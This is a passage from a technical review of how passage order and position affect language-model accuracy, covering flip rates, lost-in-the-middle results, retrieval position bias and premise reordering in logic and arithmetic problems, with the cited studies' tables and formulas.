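| Hield, tournament, Nuggets | Backward | Sacramento Kings |
| Hield, Nuggets, tournament | Backward | Denver Nuggets |
| Nuggets, Hield, tournament | Backward | Denver Nuggets |

The same six answers then give very different numbers. Over a whole dataset, each measure is the average of such values across questions.

| Measure | Value here | What it can tell us |
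|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 4/6 = 67% | The score to expect from an arbitrary order |
| Mean order effect | 100% − 33% = 67 points | Whether forward order is better on average |
| Best-worst gap | 100% − 0% = 100 points | How far the score could move with the most and least favourable orders |
| Flip rate | 100% | Whether any of the tested orders changes the answer |
| Agreement | 4/6 = 67% | How dominant the most common answer is |
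| Pairwise disagreement | 8/15 = 53% | How often two randomly chosen orders give different answers |

Only the mean order effect depends on the direction of the chain. If one of the two wrong answers had come from a forward order and the other from a backward order, this effect would fall to zero and every other value would stay the same. It is therefore the only measure here that bears directly on whether models do better when the facts appear in sequence, though the answer's position could also explain a difference.

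Testing more orders can raise the flip rate but not lower it, because a change found in earlier orders still counts. If each order independently gives the right answer with probability 0.6, the share of questions with both right and wrong answers is 48% after two orders, 72% after three and 95% after six. Pairwise disagreement about whether the answer is right stays at 48%. Flip rates are therefore hard to compare between studies that test different numbers of orders.

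In tests by Paruchuri and colleagues, which used six orders per question, stronger models changed their answers less often. On the text passages, from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a medical dataset, the flip rate was 13% for Gemini-Pro 3.1, 23% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 24% for Claude Opus 4.7. Among the open Qwen3.5 models, it ranged from 34% for the 27B version to 72% for the smallest, the 0.8B version.

Not all of these changes are failures to use evidence. Paruchuri and colleagues compared short answers as text, so two names for the same team could count as different answers. They also didn't check whether the passages contained enough information to answer each question, and a model that has to guess may well guess differently when the passages are reordered.

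Agreement across orderings can be misleading because it rewards a model for repeating the same wrong answer. *Towards Order Fairness* measures agreement over eight random orders. In one test, when researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on reordered copies of its training questions, agreement on the SearchQA dataset rose from 81.2% to 86.5%, but accuracy fell from 58.8% to 56.3%. The paper also divides questions into those a model gets right in every order, wrong in every order, or right in only some, which separates stable errors from stable correct answers.

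### When accuracy and stability part ways

The clearest comparison of accuracy with flip rate comes from multiple-choice questions. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested several ways of answering 1,140 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They rotated the answer options through every starting position, usually four, and counted a flip when the content of the model's chosen option changed. They also ran some methods four times on 100 of the questions without changing the option order.

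| Model and method | Accuracy | Flip rate | Changed in four identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 81.8% | 20.3% | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, two stages | 81.6% | 12.6% | 5 of 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, two stages with text matching | 46.7% | 0% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct answer | 59.1% | 54.7% | 10 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | 65.6% | 53.3% | 27 of 100 |

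In the two-stage method, the model first writes an answer without seeing the options, then matches it to one of them. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the flip rate by 7.6 points with almost no change in accuracy. Part of the reduction comes from the design, because Hanna and Feng reused the first-stage answer and repeated only the matching step for each rotation. When a fixed text-matching procedure replaced the model in the second stage, the flip rate was necessarily zero, but accuracy fell by 35 points.

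Llama shows the reverse. Reasoning before answering raised its accuracy by 6.5 points and left its flip rate about the same, but nearly eliminated its preference for particular positions. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the four possible positions of the right option fell from 5.6 to 0.8. A model can therefore treat all positions almost equally on average and still change its answer to more than half of the questions when the order changes.

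Llama's flip rate stayed steady with reasoning, but the repeated runs suggest that reasoning may have made it less sensitive to order while making its answers vary more from run to run. Without reasoning, Llama changed 10% of its answers across four identical runs, which leaves about 45 points of the flip rate that rerunning the same prompt doesn't explain. With reasoning, it changed 27%, leaving about 26 points. These figures are rough because the repeats covered only 100 questions.

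### Controls for a permutation test

Llama's results also show that a hosted model can give different outputs even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01 and reasoned that the remaining variation mainly reflects document order. That is plausible for short answers from a model on the researchers' own machines, but they could have tested it by running one order repeatedly. The number of repeats should match the number of orders, since a flip rate grows with the number of runs.

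The experimenter can test whether other small edits have a similar effect by keeping the passages in place and rewording the question, for example from "which team does he play for?" to "what is his team?" If rewording changes as many answers as reordering does, the model is generally unstable on those questions, and the flips are weak evidence about how it handles order.

A third control tests whether a favourable order has a real advantage or was just lucky. The experimenter could choose the best order for each question using one wording and one set of distractors, then score that order with another wording and other distractors. Most of the advantage would survive only if it were real. In the example with 20% unsettled questions, if the changes amount to a fresh random draw, the chosen order would be right only half the time on those questions in the second test, and the whole gap would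 vanish. This test would also be closer to Yu and colleagues' formal definition of an optimal order, which averages over possible distractors.

The experimenter can then check how often these confirmed best orders are forward. If they are forward far more often than the 1/k! rate expected by chance, the chain or the answer's position probably matters. If they are not, models may still do better with some orders, but not because they need the facts in sequence.

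### How many orderings to run

With two or three passages, a benchmark can run all 2 or 6 orders. Beyond that, a random sample is usually enough. The chance that K sampled orders reveal an unstable answer depends on the share p of orders that give one of two possible answers:

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a question's answers are evenly split across orders, testing three orders detects the instability 75% of the time, and testing six detects it 97% of the time. If only one order in ten gives a different answer, three orders detect it 27% of the time, six 47% and twenty 88%. Consistent with this, Paruchuri and colleagues found that three orders caught most, but not all, of the flips that six did. Six orders is a reasonable default for comparing models, but too few to show that an answer never changes.

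Every model should receive the same passage orders, fixed before the test begins. Multi-hop questions also need matched forward and backward orders, because a small random sample may contain few orders that put the passages of a long reasoning chain in sequence. Repeated runs with the same order can use a subset of the questions. With 200 questions, if 10% of answers change between repeats, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

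The headline score should be the average over these orders, reported with its uncertainty, instead of the score in the dataset's original order. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) makes a similar recommendation for evidence that has no natural order. In a test on 3,059 questions with 3 to 60 passages, averaging a model's predictions over several orders raised the per-token probability of the correct text by about 11% for Qwen2.5 7B (a log-probability gain of 0.104) and 1% for Llama 3.1 8B (a gain of 0.010).

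Paruchuri and colleagues propose making the flip rate a standard part of benchmark reports, and Hanna and Feng recommend publishing it alongside accuracy. Reports should also give the number of orders and the flip rate from identical runs. Pairwise disagreement would allow comparisons between benchmarks that use different numbers of orders. A best-worst gap is worth including as a stress test if the report states that the experimenter used the correct answers to choose the orders.

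Benchmarks should also publish the shares of questions that a model answers correctly in all, some and none of the passage orderings. Two models could both have 60% accuracy, one with shares of 50%, 20% and 30% and the other with shares of 20%, 70% and 10%. The first reliably answers half of the questions correctly, while the second does so for only a fifth.

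## Moving one answer-bearing passage through the input

A position sweep tests how a passage's position affects the model's answer when the question doesn't require combining passages. Only one passage contains the answer, and the experimenter moves it through the input while keeping the other passages in the same order. For example, we could ask "Which team does Buddy Hield play for?" and put the passage on Hield first, then fifth, then tenth among passages about other players. The question already names Hield, so the model needs only that passage to answer it.

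### The lost-in-the-middle effect

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of how the answer's position affects accuracy. For each of 2,655 search queries from Natural Questions, they gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens, one of which contained the answer. The distractors were the passages without the answer that a retriever ranked highest, ordered from most to least relevant. The question came last, and an output counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

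They also ran two baselines, one with no passages (the closed-book setting) and one with the answer passage alone. The table gives accuracy with 20 passages, by the place of the answer passage:

| Model | No passages | Answer passage alone | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
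| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |

Accuracy was usually highest when the answer passage was at the start or end of the input and lower when it was in between, which gives a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 22 points when the answer passage moved from first to tenth place. With that passage in tenth or fifteenth place, the model scored below its closed-book accuracy, so providing the 20 passages lowered its accuracy even though one of them held the answer.

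The other models' curves look different. Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B varied by less than 5 points across positions, and LongChat's accuracy barely recovered when the answer passage was at the end of the input. Adding distractors lowered MPT-30B's accuracy far more than moving the answer passage did, from 81.9% with that passage alone to 56.3% with it in the best of the five positions.

Liu and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the U-shape. A model might give the first passages more weight because search results are usually sorted by relevance, so they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly at other positions, but the U-shape remained. It also remained when they replaced the retrieved distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although every model scored higher. Repeating the question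 before the passages changed little.

Encoder-decoder models seemed less sensitive to the passage's position, but only with shorter inputs. Flan-UL2's accuracy varied by just 1.9 points across positions when the input fitted within the 2,048 tokens used in its training. With longer inputs, its accuracy also dipped when the passage was in the middle. Liu and colleagues suggest that bidirectional attention helps a model judge which passages are relevant. But Flan-UL2's attention was bidirectional at every length, so bidirectional attention alone can't prevent the dip. Research on attention and position encodings has investigated the causes of the U-shape more directly.

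The shape also varies with model size and input length. The 7B version of Llama 2 did better only when the answer was near the end, while the 13B and 70B versions did better when it was near either end. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the answer was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start.

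### Smaller differences in newer models

In October 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the 20-passage test on eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and the same five places as the 2023 study. This table gives the difference in points between each model's best and worst place, with thinking mode off:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
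|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Some difference between the best and worst of five scores is inevitable, even if place has no effect. If n is again the number of questions and f the share that switch between right and wrong, chance alone would produce an average difference of roughly

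2.33 × √(f / 2n)

With 500 questions and 10% switching, that is 2.3 points, and the difference would stay below 3.9 points 95% of the time. With 20% switching, the figures are 3.3 and 5.5 points.

In English, chance could explain the differences for every model except the smallest. In the other three languages, 11 of the 24 differences exceed 3.9 points, far more than the one or two we would expect by chance if 10% of questions switch. DeepSeek-V4's 6.2-point difference in Arabic exceeds even the limit for 20% of questions switching. Chance could explain GPT-5.2's differences in all four languages.

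Li and colleagues also report that most models still had a U-shaped curve. This shared pattern makes a small real effect more likely than the individual differences suggest. However, all the models answered the same questions, so quirks of the test set could have affected them all in the same way.

The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers drew the distractors at random from the same dataset. A question about Hield might come with 19 passages on unrelated subjects, and a model could find the right one by its title. The small differences on this test show that current models can use an obvious passage almost anywhere among 20, but not how well they would choose among several passages about basketball players. Easy distractors may not fully explain the flatter curves, since the 2023 models' curves dipped even with random passages.

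Further training on long texts may also have helped. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the language model Hunyuan-A13B through such training. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model was initially worst at predicting the answer when the relevant text was 30% to 80% of the way through, but this weakness shrank as training went on.

### Thinking mode

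Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. The models' curves became flatter, and the researchers describe thinking models as almost immune to position bias. In English, however, both models had differences of less than 3 points even without thinking, so there was little bias to remove.

To see why thinking helped, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more positions of the answer-bearing passage with thinking than without. In 25 cases, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting passages, and in 18 it had overlooked the most relevant one. The other 22 had no clear explanation. Some of the 65 would have appeared by chance even if thinking made no difference. Comparing the 65 with the questions on which thinking did worse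 would show how many.

Thinking mode gave less protection in a test by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They moved a whole task through the input instead of a passage. The task was a school-level maths problem, and the surrounding text consisted of similar problems with solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. The table gives accuracy for four newer models with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. The figure before each arrow is for the problem at the end and the figure after it is for the problem in the middle:

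| Model | Thinking | Surrounded by solved problems | Surrounded by unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 100% → 98% | 100% → 68% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | On | 98% → 90% | 100% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | On | 96% → 98% | 98% → 78% |
| GLM-5.1 | Off | 98% → 98% | 100% → 64% |

Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so small differences mean little. But the drops among unsolved problems are so large that chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, and they occurred in all three models with thinking on. With unrelated prose around the problem, five older models stayed within 4 points of their end-position accuracy at this length. At 64,000 tokens, three of the five still did, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 30 points.

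The models may have solved the wrong problem. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle position matched the solution to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their end-position accuracy at 8,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may describe the effect better than position does. In a normal reading test, this confusion is much less likely because the question stands apart from the passages. Thinking mode therefore seems to help a model find evidence for a clearly marked question, but it doesn't make every part of the input equally usable.

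### Real retrieved passages

A sweep always includes the answer passage and gives every position equal weight. A real retriever may return several passages that contain the answer, or none, and it usually puts the relevant ones near the top. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) examines how these differences change the effect of position.

They first scored how misleading each irrelevant passage was. A model received the question with that passage alone and an instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if it did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

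DE(q, p) = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | q, p)

Passages scoring above 0.8 counted as hard distractors, and those below 0.2 as weak ones. When Qwen2.5 7B received one relevant passage and four weak distractors, its accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on the relevant passage's position. Replacing the weak distractor in third position with a hard one lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on average, and doing so in fifth position, next to the question, lowered it by 7.4. Misleading passages were more harmful in the positions where a model made better use of relevant ones.

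The researchers then kept whatever passages the retriever returned. With their best retrieval system, 66% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. Relevant passages and hard distractors both tended to rank highly, so moving the top-ranked passages to favourable positions put both kinds there.

Qwen2.5 7B answered 71.0% of questions correctly with the top five passages in random order, 71.7% with the passages most likely to be relevant in the positions where it performs best, and 68.5% with the passages in the retriever's order. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% in every arrangement. Across all their tests, Cuconasu and colleagues found only one arrangement that differed significantly from random order, and they conclude that position bias has little effect in realistic systems.

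However, they compared each arrangement only with random order, not with the others. Qwen scored 2.8 points higher with the retriever's order reversed, which put the top-ranked passage next to the question, than with the order unchanged. If 20% of answers switched between right and wrong, the 95% margin for 1,500 questions would be 2.3 points, less than that difference. A system that always puts the top-ranked passage farthest from the question might therefore lose a little accuracy.

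Competition from hard distractors is only one possible reason for the small effects. If several retrieved passages contain the answer, at least one is likely to be in a good position under any order. Models can also answer some questions from memory. Llama 3.3 70B averaged about 72% on the three datasets without any passages, which left little room for their order to change its score.

#### A strong preference for the first passage

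The effect of position isn't always small when the distractors are retrieved. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models that use retrieved text to answer questions about a picture, such as who operates the railway station in a photo. They gave the models ten passages per question, including the distractors that a retriever had ranked as most relevant, and put the answer passage first, fifth or last.

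On both datasets, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 16 to 26 points higher when the answer passage came first than when it came last. With about 500 questions per test, the 95% margins of error were only about 4 points. Accuracy with the passage in the middle was much closer to accuracy with it at the end, so the curve mostly falls after the first position instead of forming a U. A 32B model still had a gap of 10.5 points. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025), an earlier study with text and images, found a U-shape, but it used different tasks and distractors.

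The picture did not cause the gap, since removing it widened the gap from 16.5 to 22.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one dataset. The retriever's ranking wasn't the main cause either. With the answer passage last, the researchers reversed the order of the distractors and looked at errors where the model had copied from one of them. It copied 73 times from the first passage, now the least relevant distractor, and 7 times from the most relevant one.

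In another test, the model received a second passage containing the answer. On 240 questions, accuracy was 50.8% with one answer passage placed first and 53.8% with another added in last place, a gain that could be due to chance. With the two answer passages in fifth and last place, accuracy was only 41.7%. *Lost at the End* points out that the test doesn't involve multi-hop reasoning, because either passage was enough to answer the question.

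The retriever's original placement of the answer passage helps reconcile these findings with the small effects in real retrieval. On 254 questions where the passage was already in the top ten, accuracy was 47.6% with the passage at its original rank, 50.8% when the researchers moved it to first place, and 42.1% when they moved it to last. The gain from moving it to first place was too small to distinguish from chance. A strong position bias can have little effect on a working system's accuracy if the retriever usually puts the best passage where the model is most accurate.

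The three models had smaller gaps, of 5 to 7 points, on text questions from the 2023 lost-in-the-middle test. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the questions and passages, even for the same model.

#### Learning from ranked distractors

Retrieval order can also create a position bias when it appears in training data. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, derive how an ideal reader would learn it. Let rⱼ be the probability that the passage in place j holds the answer. Then

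log rⱼ = log π(j) + log [F₁(xⱼ) / F₀,ⱼ(xⱼ)] + c

Here π(j) is how often the answer passage is in position j during training, and xⱼ is the passage there. F₁ is the probability of such a passage given that it is the answer passage, F₀,ⱼ is its probability given that it is a distractor in position j, and c is the same for every position. If the hardest distractors always come first, a passage that looks like an answer is weaker evidence in an early position than in a late one. A reader trained on such inputs should learn to give less weight to early passages, even if the answer passage is equally common in every position.

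Ma and colleagues tested this on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. After fine-tuning with distractors in retrieval order, it scored 53.3% with the answer passage first and 67.5% with it last. After fine-tuning with shuffled distractors, the scores were 62.2% and 65.3%. Distributing the answer passage evenly across positions is therefore not enough to remove positional information from the training data, because the order of the distractors can also carry it.

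### Shuffling the text around the answer

Another way to test order is to leave the answer-bearing sentence intact and scramble the text around it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes such a test on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models handle long inputs badly.

Chroma's researchers inserted a sentence, such as a piece of writing advice, into a long series of essays or scientific papers. They left the surrounding text intact in one version and shuffled its sentences in the other. All 18 models did better on average with the shuffled text. This is surprising, because an inserted sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay than in a jumble. Chroma offers no tested explanation.

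The same report found no notable difference in accuracy between 11 positions for the inserted sentence, although accuracy fell as inputs grew longer. Adding sentences that resembled the right one but gave a different answer lowered accuracy further. As in the maths test, competing text seems to have affected accuracy more than position did.

An independent study, *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), describes a task in which the model looks for an ordered sequence among decoys that are almost in order. Scattered decoys made the task hard, but grouping them with the correct sequence brought accuracy back to its level without decoys, and sometimes higher. The added structure helped, unlike in Chroma's test, where models did better with less structure.

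*Haystack Engineering* (2025) compared models' performance on documents in a retriever's order with their average performance over three random orders. Gemma 3 and the long-input version of Qwen2.5 did better with the retriever's order, and the gain grew with input length. Other models reacted inconsistently or did worse. This suggests that although all arrangements performed almost equally in the five- and ten-passage tests, they may not do so with much longer inputs. Neither study shuffled individual sentences, so Chroma's result still needs an independent replication.

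### What position alone predicts for forward and backward order

A position sweep can show that a model uses a passage better in some positions than in others, but it can't show whether the model connects facts. Single-paragraph BERT, for example, would have a flat curve even though it can't combine passages. Conversely, a model's curve could dip sharply in the middle even if the model connects two facts whenever it locates both.

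Sweeps are useful in another way, because they let us estimate how large a difference between forward and backward order could arise without any chain-following. Suppose two supporting passages occupy random places among 20, with the answer passage in the later place in forward order and in the earlier one in backward order. Of the 190 possible pairs of places, p is the later one in p − 1 and the earlier one in 20 − p. If a(p) is the accuracy with the answer passage in place p, and the context passage's place has no effect, then

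forward − backward = Σ a(p) × (2p − 21) / 190

where the sum runs over all 20 places. We can take a(p) from the 2023 results and draw straight lines between the five measured places. GPT-3.5 Turbo would then score about 3 points lower in forward order, because it uses the first passages best. MPT-30B would score about 1 point higher, because it slightly favours the end. A perfectly symmetrical U would give no difference at all.

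These predictions are about as large as many of the gaps that Huang and colleagues measured in causal models before fine-tuning, so those gaps could come from position bias alone. The average gap after fine-tuning, about 4 points, is larger than either prediction, but it was measured on different models and questions. To find out how much position bias contributes to a gap, an experimenter would need to run the sweep on the same reader, with the same prompt and equally hard distractors, and subtract the predicted difference from the measured one.

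## Reordering premises in logic and arithmetic problems

Artificial logic problems avoid several difficulties of reading tests. The program that generates each problem also generates its proof, so the experimenter knows which premises the answer needs and in what order. The premises can also use made-up words, which keeps a model from relying on facts in its training data. Those data may include which team Buddy Hield plays for, but whether Alice is "wozz" can only be worked out from the rules in the problem.

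In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models to compare familiar things, such as the populations of two countries, and to compare the heights of invented people from statements like "Leo is taller than Max". For 15 of the models, accuracy was higher when two items were further apart in a familiar ranking, but lower when they were further apart in an invented one, where each extra place requires another inference. Forty people showed the same contrast between a ranking they had learned and a new one. The models' results suggest that they answer the familiar questions from stored knowledge and the invented ones by working through the given statements.

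### Proofs with shuffled rules

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave four models facts such as "Alice is riff", rules such as "If fum, then wozz", and a conclusion to prove. All the conclusions were true, but an answer counted as correct only if every step of the written proof was valid, so guessing didn't help. The proofs needed 4 to 12 rules, with 200 problems for each number. Each problem came in five orders and with 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules.

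In forward order, the problem lists the rules as the proof applies them. The researchers measured how far other orders departed from this with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of rules:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau is τ = (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs in the same order as in the proof and D is the number of reversed pairs. Suppose the proof uses rules 1, 2 and 3, and the problem lists them as 2, 1, 3. Two pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33. Forward order has a tau of 1, and backward order has a tau of −1. Two supporting passages form only one pair, so their tau can only be 1 or −1. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, and a tau of 0.5 means about a quarter of them are reversed.

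The table gives the share of valid proofs for problems with 12 needed rules and no distracting ones:

| Model | Forward (τ = 1) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | Backward (τ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

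All four models did best in forward order. With 200 problems, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 points even if 40% of answers switched between right and wrong, so chance doesn't explain the losses in backward order.

PaLM 2-L did steadily worse as more pairs of rules were out of order, but GPT-4-turbo did better with the rules fully reversed than with a quarter of the pairs reversed. With ten distracting rules, GPT-4-turbo still scored 46.5% in backward order and 33.0% with a quarter of the pairs reversed (a tau of 0.5). Chen and colleagues note that backward order suits a proof that starts from the conclusion and works back to the facts. A regular order in either direction may therefore help a model that can reason both ways.

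The effect of reordering depended heavily on the length of the proof. When the proof needed only four rules, GPT-4-turbo scored 99.0% in forward order and 99.5% in backward order, but Gemini 1.0 Pro, a weaker model, already fell from 93.0% to 73.5%.

Chen and colleagues also ran a control that separates order from position. They kept the needed rules together in a block and put it at the beginning, middle or end of a list that also contained ten distracting rules. For proofs with eight rules, PaLM 2-L scored 67% to 68% in forward order and 39% to 40% in backward order, wherever the block was. Position bias therefore explains very little of the effect of order, although the prompts, at no more than 300 tokens, were much shorter than a typical reading test.

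### Inventing the missing fact

The most common error was to invent a fact. Suppose Alice is A, and the problem lists "If B, then C" before "If A, then B". A model that goes down the list reaches "If B, then C" before it has shown that Alice is B. It should skip that rule and come back to it later, but the models often stated that Alice was B without proving it.

The share of PaLM 2-L's proofs that contained invented facts rose from 8.5% in forward order to 30.0% in backward order. This increase accounts for about 70% of the model's drop in accuracy, and most of the rest came from invented rules. For GPT-4-turbo, the share with invented facts rose from 1.5% to 12.5%. At a tau of 0.5, GPT-4-turbo also wrongly declared 10.5% of the conclusions unprovable, an error it never made in backward order.

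These errors suggest that the models tend to use rules in the order they appear. The causal mask does not fully explain this tendency, because the model writes its proof after the whole list and each new step can attend to every rule. The difficulty seems to be choosing which rule to apply next. Training on texts that present information in the order it is needed may have taught models to take the next rule in the list, but Chen and colleagues leave the cause open.

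### Reordered arithmetic problems

To test more natural text, Chen and colleagues built R-GSM from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. They chose problems with at least five sentences, left the last sentence in place and rearranged the others, changing the wording slightly where grammar required it. After checking by hand that the answer stayed the same, they had 220 pairs of problems.

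| Model | Original order | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% |

These drops probably overstate the effect of a typical rearrangement. To help rewrite each problem, the researchers had a program try the possible orders until one made a model fail, and they used that order if it preserved the answer. Like the best-worst gap, a drop measured on orders chosen this way includes chance failures as well as real difficulties. A fairer test would draw one valid order at random before any model had seen the problem.

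Some of the rearranged problems also require the reader to work out the order of events, which the original text followed. In one original problem, a man withdraws 50 banknotes, loses 10 on the way home and then spends half of what remains. The rearranged version mentions the loss last, after several later transactions. The phrase "while getting home" still shows when the loss happened, but the models subtracted the 10 notes at the end. Overlooking the order of events accounted for 45% of GPT-4-turbo's errors on problems it had solved in their original form. In these cases the model had difficulty reconstructing a timeline, which a set of independent documents may not require.

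### Models trained on random rules

Earlier work suggests that a model can learn to reason from premises that are not in a helpful order. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained RoBERTa, a bidirectional model similar to BERT, to judge statements true or false from up to 16 facts and 9 rules. They generated the rules at random before working out what followed from them, so the list was not arranged to match the order of the proof.

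RoBERTa reached about 99% accuracy on new problems of the same kind. A version trained on proofs of up to three steps scored 97.6% on five-step proofs, but one trained on proofs of up to two steps scored only 37.2%. Clark and colleagues didn't compare forward with backward order, so RoBERTa might have done better, or learned faster, with the rules in sequence.

The model could also pass this task by a shortcut more easily than the 2024 one, because it only had to answer true or false and random guessing would be right half the time. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* that later analyses found such trained reasoners brittle on problems drawn from a different distribution, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts.

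### Order effects in people and newer models

People are sensitive to premise order too. Chen and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people prefer an order that lets them draw a conclusion from each premise as they read it. They also cite a 1997 experiment by Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso, in which order affected inferences of the form "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P", but not the simpler "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". The proofs in the 2024 test use only the simpler form. The 1997 experiment also varied whether the rule or the fact came first, not the order of a long list of rules, so its results aren't directly comparable with the models' results.

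Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on problems designed to provoke human errors. In a problem of this kind, the first premise is that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. The second premise is that Sally has a king. About 60% of people accept the conclusion that Mary has an ace, but it doesn't follow, because Sally could also have a king under the possibility involving John. According to the theory behind the test, people treat the first premise as a question and the second as its answer, so they discard that possibility too early.

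When Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises, between 20% and 88% of fallacious answers became correct, depending on the model (68% for GPT-4.5 and 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). These figures don't measure a gain in accuracy, because they count only answers that were wrong in the original order and leave out correct answers that reversal made wrong. Some of the wrong answers would also have changed on a second attempt anyway.

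#### Reasoning models

Es-sebbani and colleagues tested four open reasoning models on lists of constraints such as "either Ann is on the Blue team or Ben is on the Red team". The models had to decide whether the constraints could all hold together and, if so, give an arrangement that satisfied them. The researchers compared the order in which their program built each list with a random shuffle.

Order had a statistically significant effect in all four families of problems. The evidence was weakest (p = 0.035) for problems whose constraints form a chain of implications, the family closest to the 2024 proofs. In another family, shuffling improved the results, perhaps because groups of related constraints had led the models to settle on a wrong structure too early. In a separate test, changing the position of one key constraint had no significant effect. Es-sebbani and colleagues observe that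 the models often restated a problem as an unordered set of constraints before trying to solve it, which would make them less dependent on the original order.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described lines of 4 to 1,024 people using statements in random order, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". They always asked about the two people at the ends. They then sent each prompt again, either unchanged, with the statements reshuffled, or with every statement reworded ("Bob is behind Amy"). GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

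| Second prompt | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1, same answer as before | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5, same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Statements reshuffled | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| Statements reworded | 84.1% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% |

Reshuffling the premises hardly changed accuracy, and it changed answers only 3 to 4 percentage points more often than sending the same prompt twice did. Rewording hurt performance far more.

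Jiang and Zhai also reworded some of the statements while reshuffling them. GPT-5.4 changed 20.8% of its answers with reasoning turned off, but only 0.6% at high reasoning effort. However, in a longer test with 2,048 people and a different rewording scheme, its accuracy at high effort fell from 94.0% on the original prompts to 65.0% on the altered ones.

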